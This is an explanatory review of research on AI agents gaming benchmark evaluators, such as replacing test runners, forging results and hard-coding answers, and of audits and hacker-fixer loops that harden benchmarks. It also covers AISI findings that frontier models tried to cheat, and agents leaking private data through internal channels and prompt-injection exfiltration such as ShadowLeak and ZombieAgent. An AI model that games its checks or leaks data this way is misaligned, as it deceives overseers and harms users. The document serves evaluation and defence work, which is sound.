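Running the same scripted attack 120 times provides less evidence than running 120 independent attacks. If the hash check catches the script once, it will catch it every time for the same reason, so the runs are closer to a single attack. If 120 independent attacks all failed, a statistician could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 2.5%, but repeated runs of one script don't support that conclusion. Testing a second language model also adds little, because the script determines what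 the attack does whichever model is used.

The 100% results are therefore stronger evidence than the 0% results. One working attack shows that a vector is open, but a different script might succeed however many times a fixed script fails. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that an agent could manipulate the metric in subtle ways that leave the hashes unchanged, or escape through the operating system. They also suggest extending the integrity checks to configuration files, saved models and the software environment, all of which can affect a score without any edit to the scoring script.

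The claim that neither defence replaces the other depends only on the 100% results. Leakage worked with the evaluator locked, and tampering worked with the test files blocked. A cleverer attack on either defence would raise its 0% result, which would make that defence look worse but would not make the two interchangeable.

### Doubts about the natural runs

The results from natural agents are much less certain. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion, both from the beginning of 2024 or shortly before. They were small even then, and far less capable than the agents that companies use in late 2026. A model that small may have edited the scoring code because it was confused about which file to improve. The benchmark records what the agent did to the files, so its count of attempts does not show whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

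Prasad and colleagues' work with newer agents gives some reason to doubt that leakage would remain absent. In BaitBench, the test labels were visible in a file, but the instructions forbade using them except through the evaluator. They found that on one task, agents often read the labels anyway and used them to compare candidate models. They also cite earlier reports of leading models altering evaluation software and finding encrypted answers, so both vectors occur among more capable systems. Hamin and Edelman warn that models may also have had chances to learn reward hacking during training.

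The tampering rate of 0.5 that Atinafu and Cohen report is also ambiguous. It could mean that every agent tampers about half the time, or that the agents are an even mixture of those that always tamper and those that never do. If each of 120 episodes were a fair coin toss, exactly 60 would contain tampering only about 7% of the time. Exact halves in several sets of runs would therefore suggest a mixture, but rates that were merely rounded to 0.5 would not.

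Sorting the patches from individual episodes by agent and task would show which agents tampered and on which tasks. If one type of agent did all the tampering, the experiment would show that one of two agents tends to tamper, and the 50% would reflect how often the experimenters ran it. Running more episodes with the same two agents would make the figure look more precise without making it more informative about agents in general.

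Other benchmarks have found very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks that offered shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby metadata or tampering with functions relevant to the evaluation. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. In BaitBench, judges classified 57.1% of submissions as reward hacking. Rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%.

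These figures measure different things, since the tasks, shortcuts and definitions all differ. The wording of the task may also matter a great deal. In small preliminary tests, Prasad and colleagues ran PostTrainBench with its usual rules and again without the four rules that explicitly forbade certain kinds of cheating. None of the four runs with those rules showed cheating, compared with four of the five without them. The runs also differed in length and in the model that the agent was training, so they give only a rough indication, but they are still a good reason not to assume that Atinafu and Cohen's 50% applies in another setting.

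The leakage count may also be too low, because the logger works inside the process that runs the training code and can miss a file that a separate program opens on the code's behalf. A count of zero therefore doesn't prove that there were no attempts. Atinafu and Cohen propose monitoring at the operating-system level, which would cover those other programs. In the meantime, the saved patches provide a partial check, because an agent would normally have had to write code to launch another program that read the data.

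If train_deny relies on the same mechanism as the logger, both could miss the same reads. The scripted leakage attack would not have revealed this gap if it always opened the files directly. The gap would weaken the protection train_deny provides, but it would not change the finding that locking the evaluator leaves leakage open, because the scripted leakage attacks succeeded against that defence.

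### What full locking leaves open

The combined regime stopped both scripted attacks, but it protects against less than its name suggests. Atinafu and Cohen say that it does not cover every attack, and give poisoned training data as one exception. *BenchShield* points out more generally that an agent may respect every declared boundary and still exploit a weak criterion for success. A record of which files the agent opened and edited cannot show whether its work did what the task intended.

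In one BaitBench task, an agent can take a shortcut that resembles memorising customers instead of reading their messages. The shortcut does not require opening the test answers or editing the evaluator, so neither of Atinafu and Cohen's defences would stop it. Judges classified 82.5% of submissions on this task as reward hacking.

The score can also leak information about the test data. Another BaitBench task asks agents to predict labels that are coin flips, so no honest method has an expected accuracy above 50% on new examples. The agents could submit predictions to the evaluator as often as they liked within the time limit. In the smallest version of the task, the public test set had only 20 examples. An agent that submitted 100 lists of random guesses would have an 88% chance of getting at least 15 right on at least one list, and could then report an accuracy of 75% or more.

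Prasad and colleagues checked for this kind of inflation by scoring each final solution again on hidden data. On the coin-flip task, accuracy fell by a median of 25 percentage points in the cases that judges had classified as reward hacking, and by half a point in the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores when classifying the cases, so the difference does not independently confirm their labels. The agents could not edit the evaluator, so R equals S here, and the results show how large S − G can become under that condition.

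An agent could obtain such a score by reading the forbidden labels or by repeatedly adjusting its predictions to the feedback. Blocking access to the test files would prevent only the first method. To limit what the feedback reveals, the benchmark would have to restrict how often the agent can request a score, or keep a final test set that never gives feedback.

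## What happens when benchmark exploits are patched one at a time

Atinafu and Cohen chose two attack vectors in advance and built a defence for each. Public benchmark maintainers usually learn about an exploit because an agent has used it, and then they patch that particular exploit.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix real past bugs in open-source software, blocked one exploit early. It grades each fix by running the project's own tests, and it restores the test files first, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. When CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs, it found that several models had edited the tests anyway and failed every time. OpenAI's o4-mini did this most often, with eight detected instances. But o4-mini also passed five tasks without properly fixing the bug, by removing checks from the program or adding code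 that handled only the test cases. Another OpenAI model, o3, passed two tasks after finding a newer version of the software that already included the fix.

These successes were rare. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by looking up code in at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. The success rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities.

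CAISI has since taken its coding evaluations offline. This stops an agent from fetching newer code from the web, but not from commenting out a check. For hard-coded answers, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests hidden tests that use different values. An offline agent can also still read whatever is already in its folder. CAISI found Claude Opus 4 reading later changes in the project history stored there, although none contained the fix it needed.

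### Ten benchmarks and eight kinds of flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for such flaws before agents could exploit them. They cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers had claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but which had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project history. From incidents like this, they identified eight classes of flaw, each of which breaks an assumption the evaluator depends on.

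| Flaw class | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent cannot change the environment in which scoring happens |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent cannot reach the reference answers |
| Code execution in the evaluator | The evaluator handles the agent's text as data and never runs it |
| Prompt injection of a judge | A language model that grades an answer will not obey instructions in it |
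| Weak string matching | An answer that contains the right words is right |
| Evaluation logic gaps | Whatever the scorer checks amounts to doing the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | Results that come from the agent's environment are genuine |
| Excessive permissions | Powers that the task does not need will do no harm |

Their auditing system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first reads the benchmark's code and maps each place where the evaluator handles something a test-taker could influence. It then searches those places for the eight flaws, and finally builds an exploit and runs it. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and can use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

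BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for programming, web browsing, desktop software and other work. Its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A maintainer could therefore fix dozens of single-task flaws, and anyone who found a flaw affecting every task could still get a near-perfect score.

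The audit measured which exploits were possible, and Wang and colleagues say they did not show that leading models use them in ordinary runs. BenchJack also had the evaluator's source code, which a model taking the test may not have.

### A second audit after the patches

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, with success rates near zero. The researchers ran BenchJack again on the patched versions to look for new exploits.

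| Benchmark | Tasks hacked before patching | Tasks hacked by new exploits after patching |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

Only the last four patches cut the hackable share by more than half.

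After AgentBench was patched, the number of tasks found to be hackable fell from 300 to 135, but the two sets had no tasks in common. The first exploit worked on all 300 database tasks in the main set and on nothing else. After the patch, no exploit succeeded on the database tasks, and all 135 successes came from tasks about operating a computer. The patches had tightened the checks on those tasks, so they were probably exploitable all along. If so, at least 435 of the 903 tasks (48%) were exploitable at the start, and the first audit understated the problem.

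In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, some tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so. An agent could pass these by declaring failure immediately. After the patch, the benchmark accepted that answer only if the agent had taken at least three other actions, on the assumption that these would be attempts at the task. With the new exploit, an agent passed 29 tasks by taking three actions that did nothing and then declaring failure.

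Wang and colleagues patched and re-attacked the four benchmarks in the bottom rows in three rounds. The hackable share fell in every round and ended below 10% on all four, reaching zero on OSWorld and WebArena. They had picked these four because the first patches had worked comparatively well there, so the result does not suggest that three rounds would fix the other six. The zeros mean only that BenchJack found no more exploits. Because Claude Code did both the patching and the attacking, an exploit it tends to overlook could have survived every round.

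### When the agent and the evaluator share a machine

Most of the patches that failed did so because the agent could alter the software that carried out their checks. In benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, the tests run in the same container as the agent. A container is a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs. The agent often has administrator rights there, so it can replace the programs that will later run the tests.

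Terminal-Bench's patch put a secret random marker before and after the test results, so that the evaluator would ignore anything an agent printed elsewhere. The new exploit replaced the program that ran the tests, so forged results appeared between the genuine markers.

Sharing a process (a single running program) is even worse, because the agent's code and the scoring code then use the same memory. NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, runs the agent's code inside the evaluator. Its patch checked whether that code had changed the scoring functions and, if so, restored them. But the scoring also relied on a standard mathematics library that honest solutions need too, and the patch did not check the library. Wang and colleagues write that "a code-only patch cannot move the trust boundary back into place", so the maintainers would have to run the agent's code somewhere else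 to fix this properly.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which both ask agents to repair software, show how much separating the agent from the grading can help. Exploits initially scored 100% on both. The patch for Verified rejected submissions containing certain configuration files that the testing software loads automatically. But the tests also load and run ordinary project code, and a new exploit placed there passed 400 of 500 tasks (80%). The patch for Pro moved the program that reads the test results out of the container, made the working folder read-only and cut off the network. New exploits passed 171 of 731 tasks (23%).

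The exploits still worked on 171 of Pro's 731 tasks, or 23%. All 171 were in Python projects, so the exploits worked on 64% of the 266 Python tasks and none of the 465 tasks in other languages. The agent could no longer replace the outside program, but that program still relied on what the tests printed, and in Python the agent's code could still control that output.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of a lasting patch was whether something outside the agent's control produced the data the grader reads. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some only partly separated the scoring from the agent. AgentBench's patch, for example, moved one step of the scoring to a fresh container but left later steps in the agent's container.

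Separation also doesn't protect against leaked answers. Removing the private answers from the agent's container in MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, stopped the agent from reading them there. But the share of hackable tasks stayed at 99% because the test questions came from public datasets, and an agent with internet access could match them to the published labels.

### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

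Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave the attacker less information by hiding the verifier, or evaluator. They told three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 they succeeded on 13 of 89, far below the near-total success of BenchJack's exploits on Terminal-Bench. An attacker who can read the evaluator evidently finds many more exploits. Zhong and colleagues released the 323 tasks, with 3,632 recorded hacks, as the Terminal Wrench dataset.

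Many tasks had several unrelated weaknesses. One asked the agent to install a display driver so that a server without a monitor could take screenshots at three resolutions. The models found three ways to pass without a working display:

- They installed empty packages that had the right names.
- They started a dummy process that looked like the display server.
- They replaced the command that reports the available resolutions with one that printed the expected answer.

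A check that the reporting command is genuine would stop the last of these and leave the other two.

Zhong and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and repair. One language model, the hacker, tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, edits the verifier to block that exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system discards the edit if the solver fails. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or ten rounds have passed. The hacker can read the verifier's code in most rounds, and fixers working on different tasks can share general-purpose patches.

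They tested the loop on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Its verifier checks that the output is correct and then computes a speedup, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. They collected 15 exploits from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry them out. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0%. When the same model had to invent its own attacks, the rate fell from 76% to 0%, although the hacker and fixer had both used a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash.

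Those zeros apply to a fixed collection of attacks, which Zhong and colleagues generated once and scored against each version of the verifier. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when they stopped the loop after 14 iterations. One of its exploits slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up the submission, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. The verifier's design relied on submissions affecting only their own running time. None of 49 attempts by a model that could not read the verifier found this exploit.

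### Patches that also block honest work

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver to save time. The reference solution never used the standard method for loading custom graphics code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. The final verifier stopped every attack in the collection, but it also rejected every honest solution. The researchers later corrected this by having the fixer relax two restrictions, then applied the same change to earlier versions of the verifier.

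The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show what the restrictions had been hiding.

| Version of the verifier | Known exploits that succeed | Self-invented attacks that succeed | Honest solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Iteration 5, before relaxing | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 5, after relaxing | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Iteration 8, before relaxing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 8, after relaxing | 0% | 0% | 98% |

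At iteration 5, the verifier seemed almost secure because it rejected nearly everything. Attackers and honest programmers both had to load custom code, so breaking that step stopped both. Relaxing the verifier so that honest solutions could pass again also let through many attacks that the fixer had never addressed. By iteration 8, other patches blocked those attacks, so the same relaxation did not let them through.

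The hidden weakness also depended on which model was attacking. For Claude Opus 4.7, relaxing the verifier at iteration 5 raised honest passes from 0% to 92% but left its success with known exploits at 15%. Testing only that model would have made the change look safe.

Patching also did not make the verifier steadily stronger. With the same relaxation, 2% of Gemini's self-invented attacks succeeded at iteration 2 and 61% at iteration 5. The submissions were identical, so the edits in between must have removed or weakened a check that had worked.

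Terminal-Bench was a harder case because its tasks have less in common. Across 77 tasks, attacks that Gemini invented itself succeeded 39% of the time before the loop and 17% afterwards. The success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%, even though a language model had served as the solver throughout. One patched task, for instance, compared the agent's mathematics with a reference and so rejected valid solutions that took a different approach.

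These success rates are per attempt, and an attacker can make several. Zhong and colleagues tried eight known exploits on each task. Before patching, at least one worked on every task, and after patching, at least one still worked on 92% of tasks. The patches made each exploit somewhat less reliable but left few tasks safe from all eight.

A patch can also help an attacker. In one variant of the loop, the hacker could not read the verifier, so it never discovered the kind of exploit on the known list. After this loop finished, the success rate of the known exploits was 7.8 percentage points higher than before, excluding solutions that a judge found honest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fixer had added extra scripts, which those exploits could also take over.

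### Which exploits remain after hardening

A lower overall exploit rate may mean that every kind of cheating has become rarer, or that some kinds have disappeared while others are as common as before. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports one of the largest reductions, but it is hard to tell which happened.

The benchmark's hardened version removes nearby files that the task does not require, varies file names and intermediate results, checks that the agent performed each step, and moves the grader outside the agent's environment with strict rules on format. Together, these four measures cut the exploit rate by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

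The most effective single measure, moving and tightening the grader, removed 41.5% of the exploits, and varying the names and results removed 20%. The four measures' separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 5.7 points they achieved together. Some exploits must have been stoppable by more than one measure, while others needed a particular one.

The paper sorts exploits into six types. Faking or skipping required steps made up 31% of the total and leakage 24%. But for the hardened runs, the paper gives only one overall rate. That rate, 0.8%, is about an eighth of the original, so a type that made up an eighth of the total could have continued unchanged while the other five disappeared. Code written to fit the visible examples is a plausible candidate, since none of the four measures is aimed mainly at it.

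The low rate might not hold on harder work. Without the hardening, all 13 models cheated more on versions of the tasks that took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 0% on the standard tasks, even though the shortcuts were open, and 1.8% on the harder ones, which is too small a change to be conclusive by itself.

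### Detectors have blind spots too

Some maintainers leave a hole open and try to catch the agents that use it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of catching them. They gave coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 154 difficult programming problems, with the tests in a folder that the agents could read and edit. Nine of the problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers.

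The simplest detector looked for changes to the test files. Human reviewers confirmed 13 submissions across the three agents with hard-coded answers, in which the program recognised test cases instead of solving the general problem. The detector missed all of them because the agents had only read the test files. It did flag one run in which Google's agent edited a test script and several others in which it deleted test files. The submitted solutions in those runs were all correct, and the agent seems to have deleted the files out of a habit of tidying up.

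Another detector ran hidden tests after the agent had finished. Hard-coded answers usually fail these tests, but three of the Anthropic agent's solutions passed every visible and hidden test using a rule of thumb that did not solve the problem in general. Hidden tests can also wrongly flag honest attempts that miss an unusual case.

A language model acting as judge did best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed none of the known cases and raised one false alarm, although there were too few cases to rank the better judges. The judge received only the problem and the agent's final program, so it could not have detected an edited test file. The file check would therefore still be useful alongside it, even though it performed poorly here.

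### Whether agents switch to another exploit

When one way to cheat is closed, agents do not always look for another. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain entries. It found a file of precomputed answers nearby and copied them. In the hardened version of the task, which did not include that file, o3 did the search properly.

Other agents are more persistent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed its tests of hacking skill in July 2026, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models examined had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. Models often tried several methods, sometimes within a single run. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model working on it eventually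 ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt failed because the system was secure.

The clearest test of switching is *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs under the ordinary instructions and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. The kind of cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

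That shift could have happened without any model switching methods. Suppose that web searches had accounted for 25 percentage points of the original 33 and probing for 8. If the instructions cut searches to 2.5 points and probing to 6, probing would rise from a quarter of all cheating to about 70%, despite becoming less common. Probing would have to rise as a share of all runs to show that models had switched. Four models did cheat more under anti-cheating instructions, so the instructions backfired for them regardless of which method they used.

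Newer models may attempt exploits less often. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a December report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This would make their scores more believable, but it would not repair the benchmarks, because BenchJack's exploits would still work for any model that tried them.

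## Private data that escapes by a channel the defence does not watch

Privacy defences can be as narrow as benchmark patches. An output filter checks only the final answer. It may keep customers' telephone numbers out of the coding agent's report, but the agent may already have sent them to the data-cleaning agent, saved them in its notes or put them in a web request.

El Yagoubi and colleagues published AgentLeak in February 2026 to measure how much private data gets out in these other ways.

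### How AgentLeak detects a leak

AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios, split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each one gives the agents a task and a "vault" of private fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers. A typical vault holds 29 fields, of which the task needs three. Two experts rated how necessary each field was for the task, and a field was allowed only if both rated it definitely or probably required. Any other vault field that appears in a channel counts as a leak.

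Five language models ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator that delegates work to a second agent. After excluding 21 runs that timed out or produced incomplete records, the researchers had 4,979 paired traces. The software can record seven channels, but at this scale the researchers measured only the final answer, messages between the agents, and shared memory.

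The detector combines three tests. The first searches for unique marker strings that the researchers placed in the vault, and the second for recognisable formats such as card numbers. The third uses a small language model to detect private facts that have been reworded. On 1,000 labelled passages, the three tests together found 93% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the clean passages. Without the language model, the other two tests found only 18% of the leaks.

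El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because the detector misses some leaks, but false alarms also inflate the rates. An expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks agreed with 94 of them, so neither kind of error is likely to explain the large differences between channels. Small rates are less certain. For example, false alarms could account for a good part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3.3% leak rate in final answers.

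Half of the scenarios contain no attack. In the rest, an attacker either controls outside content, such as a web page, or has compromised part of the system. The attacks made little difference to how often private fields appeared in messages between agents. This happened in 69.3% of traces without an attack, 70.6% when the attacker controlled outside content and 66.3% when the attacker had compromised part of the system. The paper also reports an attack success rate of 79.9%, but that figure counts any leak in an attacked scenario as a success, and most of those leaks would probably have happened without the attack.

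### What an output filter leaves untouched

The researchers tested several defences on a smaller set of scenarios without attacks. They chose these scenarios because the tasks tend to lead agents to disclose a lot.

| Defence | Leaks in the final answer | Leaks in messages or memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Output sanitizer | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |
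| Privacy prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |

The output sanitizer removed nearly all leaks from the final answer and none from the internal channels. It processes only the final answer, so making it better at recognising private data would not reduce the internal leaks. LlamaGuard and PromptGuard, two filtering models from Meta, also work at the edge of the system and had almost the same result.

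The privacy prompt failed for a different reason. It instructs the agents, so in principle it could affect everything they write, but it cut final-answer leaks by 60% and internal leaks by only 6%. El Yagoubi and colleagues observe that agents often disregard such instructions when they coordinate with each other. A better prompt or a better-trained model might therefore reduce leaks in internal messages, but a better output filter could not.

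With the sanitizer in place, anyone who audits only final answers would find leaks in 1% of runs, although at least 31% still leak somewhere.

Still, the sanitizer reduced the share of runs that leaked from at least 48% to at most 32%, if the 31% counts every run that leaked by either internal channel. The share fell because many of the runs that leaked without the sanitizer had leaked only in the final answer.

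The sanitizer may also work less well on other data. In a breakdown of 226 detected leaks, 82% were paraphrases, such as saying that an account held more than $50,000 instead of giving the exact balance. A filter that searches only for known formats would miss these. The sanitizer removed 98% of final-answer leaks, so it must have recognised paraphrases, removed text very broadly, or faced few paraphrases in these scenarios.

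In a separate experiment, the researchers filtered the internal channels instead, using a prototype that masked forbidden fields in messages between agents and in anything the agents wrote to memory. Over 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while leaks in the final answer stayed at about 8%. The sanitizer showed the reverse pattern, and together the two results resemble Atinafu and Cohen's finding that each defence stops only its own vector. However, the two experiments used different scenarios, and neither tested both filters together.

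The internal filter also lowered task success from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because it masked data that some agents needed. When the researchers banned all sharing of sensitive data between agents in another 50 scenarios, task success fell to between 35% and 65%. A filter that lets necessary fields through reduces task success much less than a complete ban, but somebody has to decide in advance which fields each task needs.

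### The same runs leak through several channels

Across all 4,979 traces, private data leaked in 27.2% of final answers, 68.8% of message exchanges and 46.7% of memories. If these leaks were statistically independent, the formula for total risk would give

1 − (0.728 × 0.312 × 0.533) ≈ 0.88

so about 88% of traces would leak somewhere. The actual total was 68.9%, only just above the minimum of 68.8% set by the leakiest channel, so the leaks overlap almost as much as they possibly could. Nearly every trace that leaked in its final answer or memory had also leaked in a message.

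This overlap is just as strong within each model, so it is not just an effect of pooling careless and careful models. GPT-4o's total is 76.8%, the same as its rate for messages alone, and none of the five models has a total more than 0.4 points above its message rate.

The overlap largely determines how much a company gains by closing a channel. The table assumes that closing one channel doesn't change what leaks through the others.

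| Channels closed completely | Traces that still leak |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Final answer | 68.8% |
| Memory | 68.9% |
| Messages between agents | 46.7% to 68.9% |
| Final answer and memory | 68.8% |
| Final answer and messages | 46.7% |
| Messages and memory | 27.2% |
| All three | 0% |

A perfect output filter would reduce the total by only 0.1 percentage points. In the defence experiment, the sanitizer gained at least 16 points because the final answer was the leakier channel. The value of an output filter therefore depends heavily on the tasks. The total also hides some of the benefit, since a trace that leaks one field through one channel counts the same as a trace that leaks 20 fields through three.

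Every row with a large improvement includes messages. In the interceptor experiment, however, masking the messages did not reduce leaks in the final answer, perhaps because the agent writing that answer still had access to the vault. Messages might seem to cause the other leaks, because a second agent can only reveal what the coordinator has passed on. But despite the strong correlation between message leaks and final-answer leaks, the experiment does not support the idea that a defence on messages would protect the final answer. It could have missed a modest effect, since final answers leaked in only about 8% of 120 scenarios.

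The paper's headline figure is that checks on final answers miss 41.7% of violations. The 41.7% is 2,076 traces out of all 4,979, including those that leaked nothing. An auditor who read only final answers would miss about 60% of the roughly 3,430 traces that did leak. The share of all traces that leaked internally but had a clean final answer ranged from 24.6% in corporate work to 62.4% in healthcare.

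### Is internal sharing a leak?

A hospital might object that nobody outside has learned anything when one of its own agents sends another a patient's full record. On this view, only the final answer matters among the three channels, and adding a second agent improved privacy, because the share of runs with a leak in the final answer fell from 43.2% to 27.2%. But if internal sharing counts, the second agent made privacy worse, raising the total leak rate from 43.2% to 68.9%.

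El Yagoubi and colleagues reply by distinguishing a breach of policy from an increase in risk and from an actual breach of confidentiality. Their benchmark measures breaches of a data-minimisation policy. They argue that unnecessary messages between agents make exposure to an outsider more likely, not that every such message exposes data. An attacker may later hijack the receiving agent, a developer may copy its logs, or its memory may outlast the task. They also cite European, American and Canadian privacy rules that require organisations to limit unnecessary internal use of personal data, although how those rules apply to messages between agents remains unsettled.

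The reply is persuasive for medical records, where unnecessary internal sharing may break the rules. A company whose agents handle less sensitive data could reasonably accept some unnecessary internal sharing. The 68.9% figure does not measure the chance that a stranger obtains the data.

Leaks through two other channels, tool requests and system logs, weaken the hospital's objection. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents put private fields into their requests to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. System logs also often contained private data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most careful of the five models in final answers and messages, leaked to tools in 74% of scenarios and to logs in 85%. A tool may belong to another company, in which case sharing data with it is not internal in the hospital's sense. Neither the output sanitizer nor the filter on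 messages and memory would have stopped this sharing.

### Leakage in newer agents

Developers have since replaced all five models that AgentLeak tested with more capable ones. Newer models still leak, but benchmarks count leaks differently, so comparing their leak rates cannot show whether models have improved.

*AgentCIScope* (October 2026) tests whether agents respect contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. It reports the share of tasks in which agents leaked information in a single run and the share in which they leaked it at least once in five runs.

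| Agent | Leaked in one run | Leaked in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus 5 | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.4% | 68.7% |

These agents completed more than 93% of the tasks when nothing interfered, so incompetence doesn't explain the leaks. The software around the model also affected how much it leaked. Opus 5 leaked less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, but GPT-6 Astra leaked less in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own agent software, so a company can't infer its agent's leak rate from the model alone.

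Claude Code with Opus 5 leaked at least once in five runs on 46.0% of tasks. If every run of every task had the same independent 32.5% chance of leaking, that figure would be about 86%, so some tasks must leak much more often than others. Even so, a single run of each task would have missed nearly a third of the tasks that leaked at some point.

More capable agents do not reliably leak less private data. *Loose Lips* (2026) studied agents that hold a user's private memories while they talk to another agent. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, leaked more than comparable models that do not. Agents also leaked more in longer conversations and when they completed their task more fully. But smaller models often leaked more than larger ones.

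It is also unclear which channel deserves the most attention. In AgentLeak, messages leaked more often than memory, but *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found that memory leaked almost every time it could. Leaks elsewhere were frequent but partial, and depended on the channel and the model's provider. Comparisons are difficult because benchmarks rarely test the whole system. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, found that every benchmark it covered tested only one of the places where an agent handles data.

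### ShadowLeak and the ban on altering links

ChatGPT's defences closed one route and left another open. Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in February 2025, can search the web or a user's email and write a report. On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI that an email with hidden instructions could make this agent send private details from the inbox to an outside server, even if the user never opened the email. Radware called the flaw ShadowLeak.

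The agent sent the data out in a web address it requested while it was still working, so a filter on the finished report would not have caught it. Radware (2025) explained that the request came from OpenAI's servers and left no trace on the customer's own network. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware had seen no attackers using it.

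OpenAI later published an email from a 2025 attack that closely resembles the one in ShadowLeak, and reported that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing. The email relied on plausible business requests and false claims of authority, the kind of deception that OpenAI says input filters usually miss.

To stop data from leaving in this way, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it had received them. This rule relied on the assumption that an agent can leak private data through an address only by writing the data into it. But an agent also conveys information by which addresses it opens, even if it changes none of them.

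On 26 September 2025, 23 days after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported an attack that exploited this gap. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the attack as a complete bypass of the ban. Embrace The Red's security blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that its author had already described the same trick in 2023.

### A rule that covered only one order

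ZombieAgent also got around a restriction on ChatGPT's memory. Connectors let ChatGPT read outside services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and its Memory feature keeps information from one conversation to the next. Once a chat had used a connector, ChatGPT could not use Memory in that chat. This rule was presumably meant to stop a hostile email from planting something that would last into later conversations.

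This rule covered only cases in which ChatGPT used a connector and then Memory, not the reverse. Uploaded files could also change Memory, and they did not count as connectors. Radware showed that an attacker could use these gaps to keep taking data from later conversations, long after the user had shared the original file.

Two features can be used in two orders, but ten features have 90 ordered pairs, and a rule against one sequence covers only one of them. OpenAI could have closed this particular gap by banning Memory and connectors from sharing a chat in either order, but that would also have prevented legitimate uses, such as answering an email using the user's saved preferences.

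OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Radware's first report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates the public disclosure to 8 January 2026.

### OpenAI's later defences

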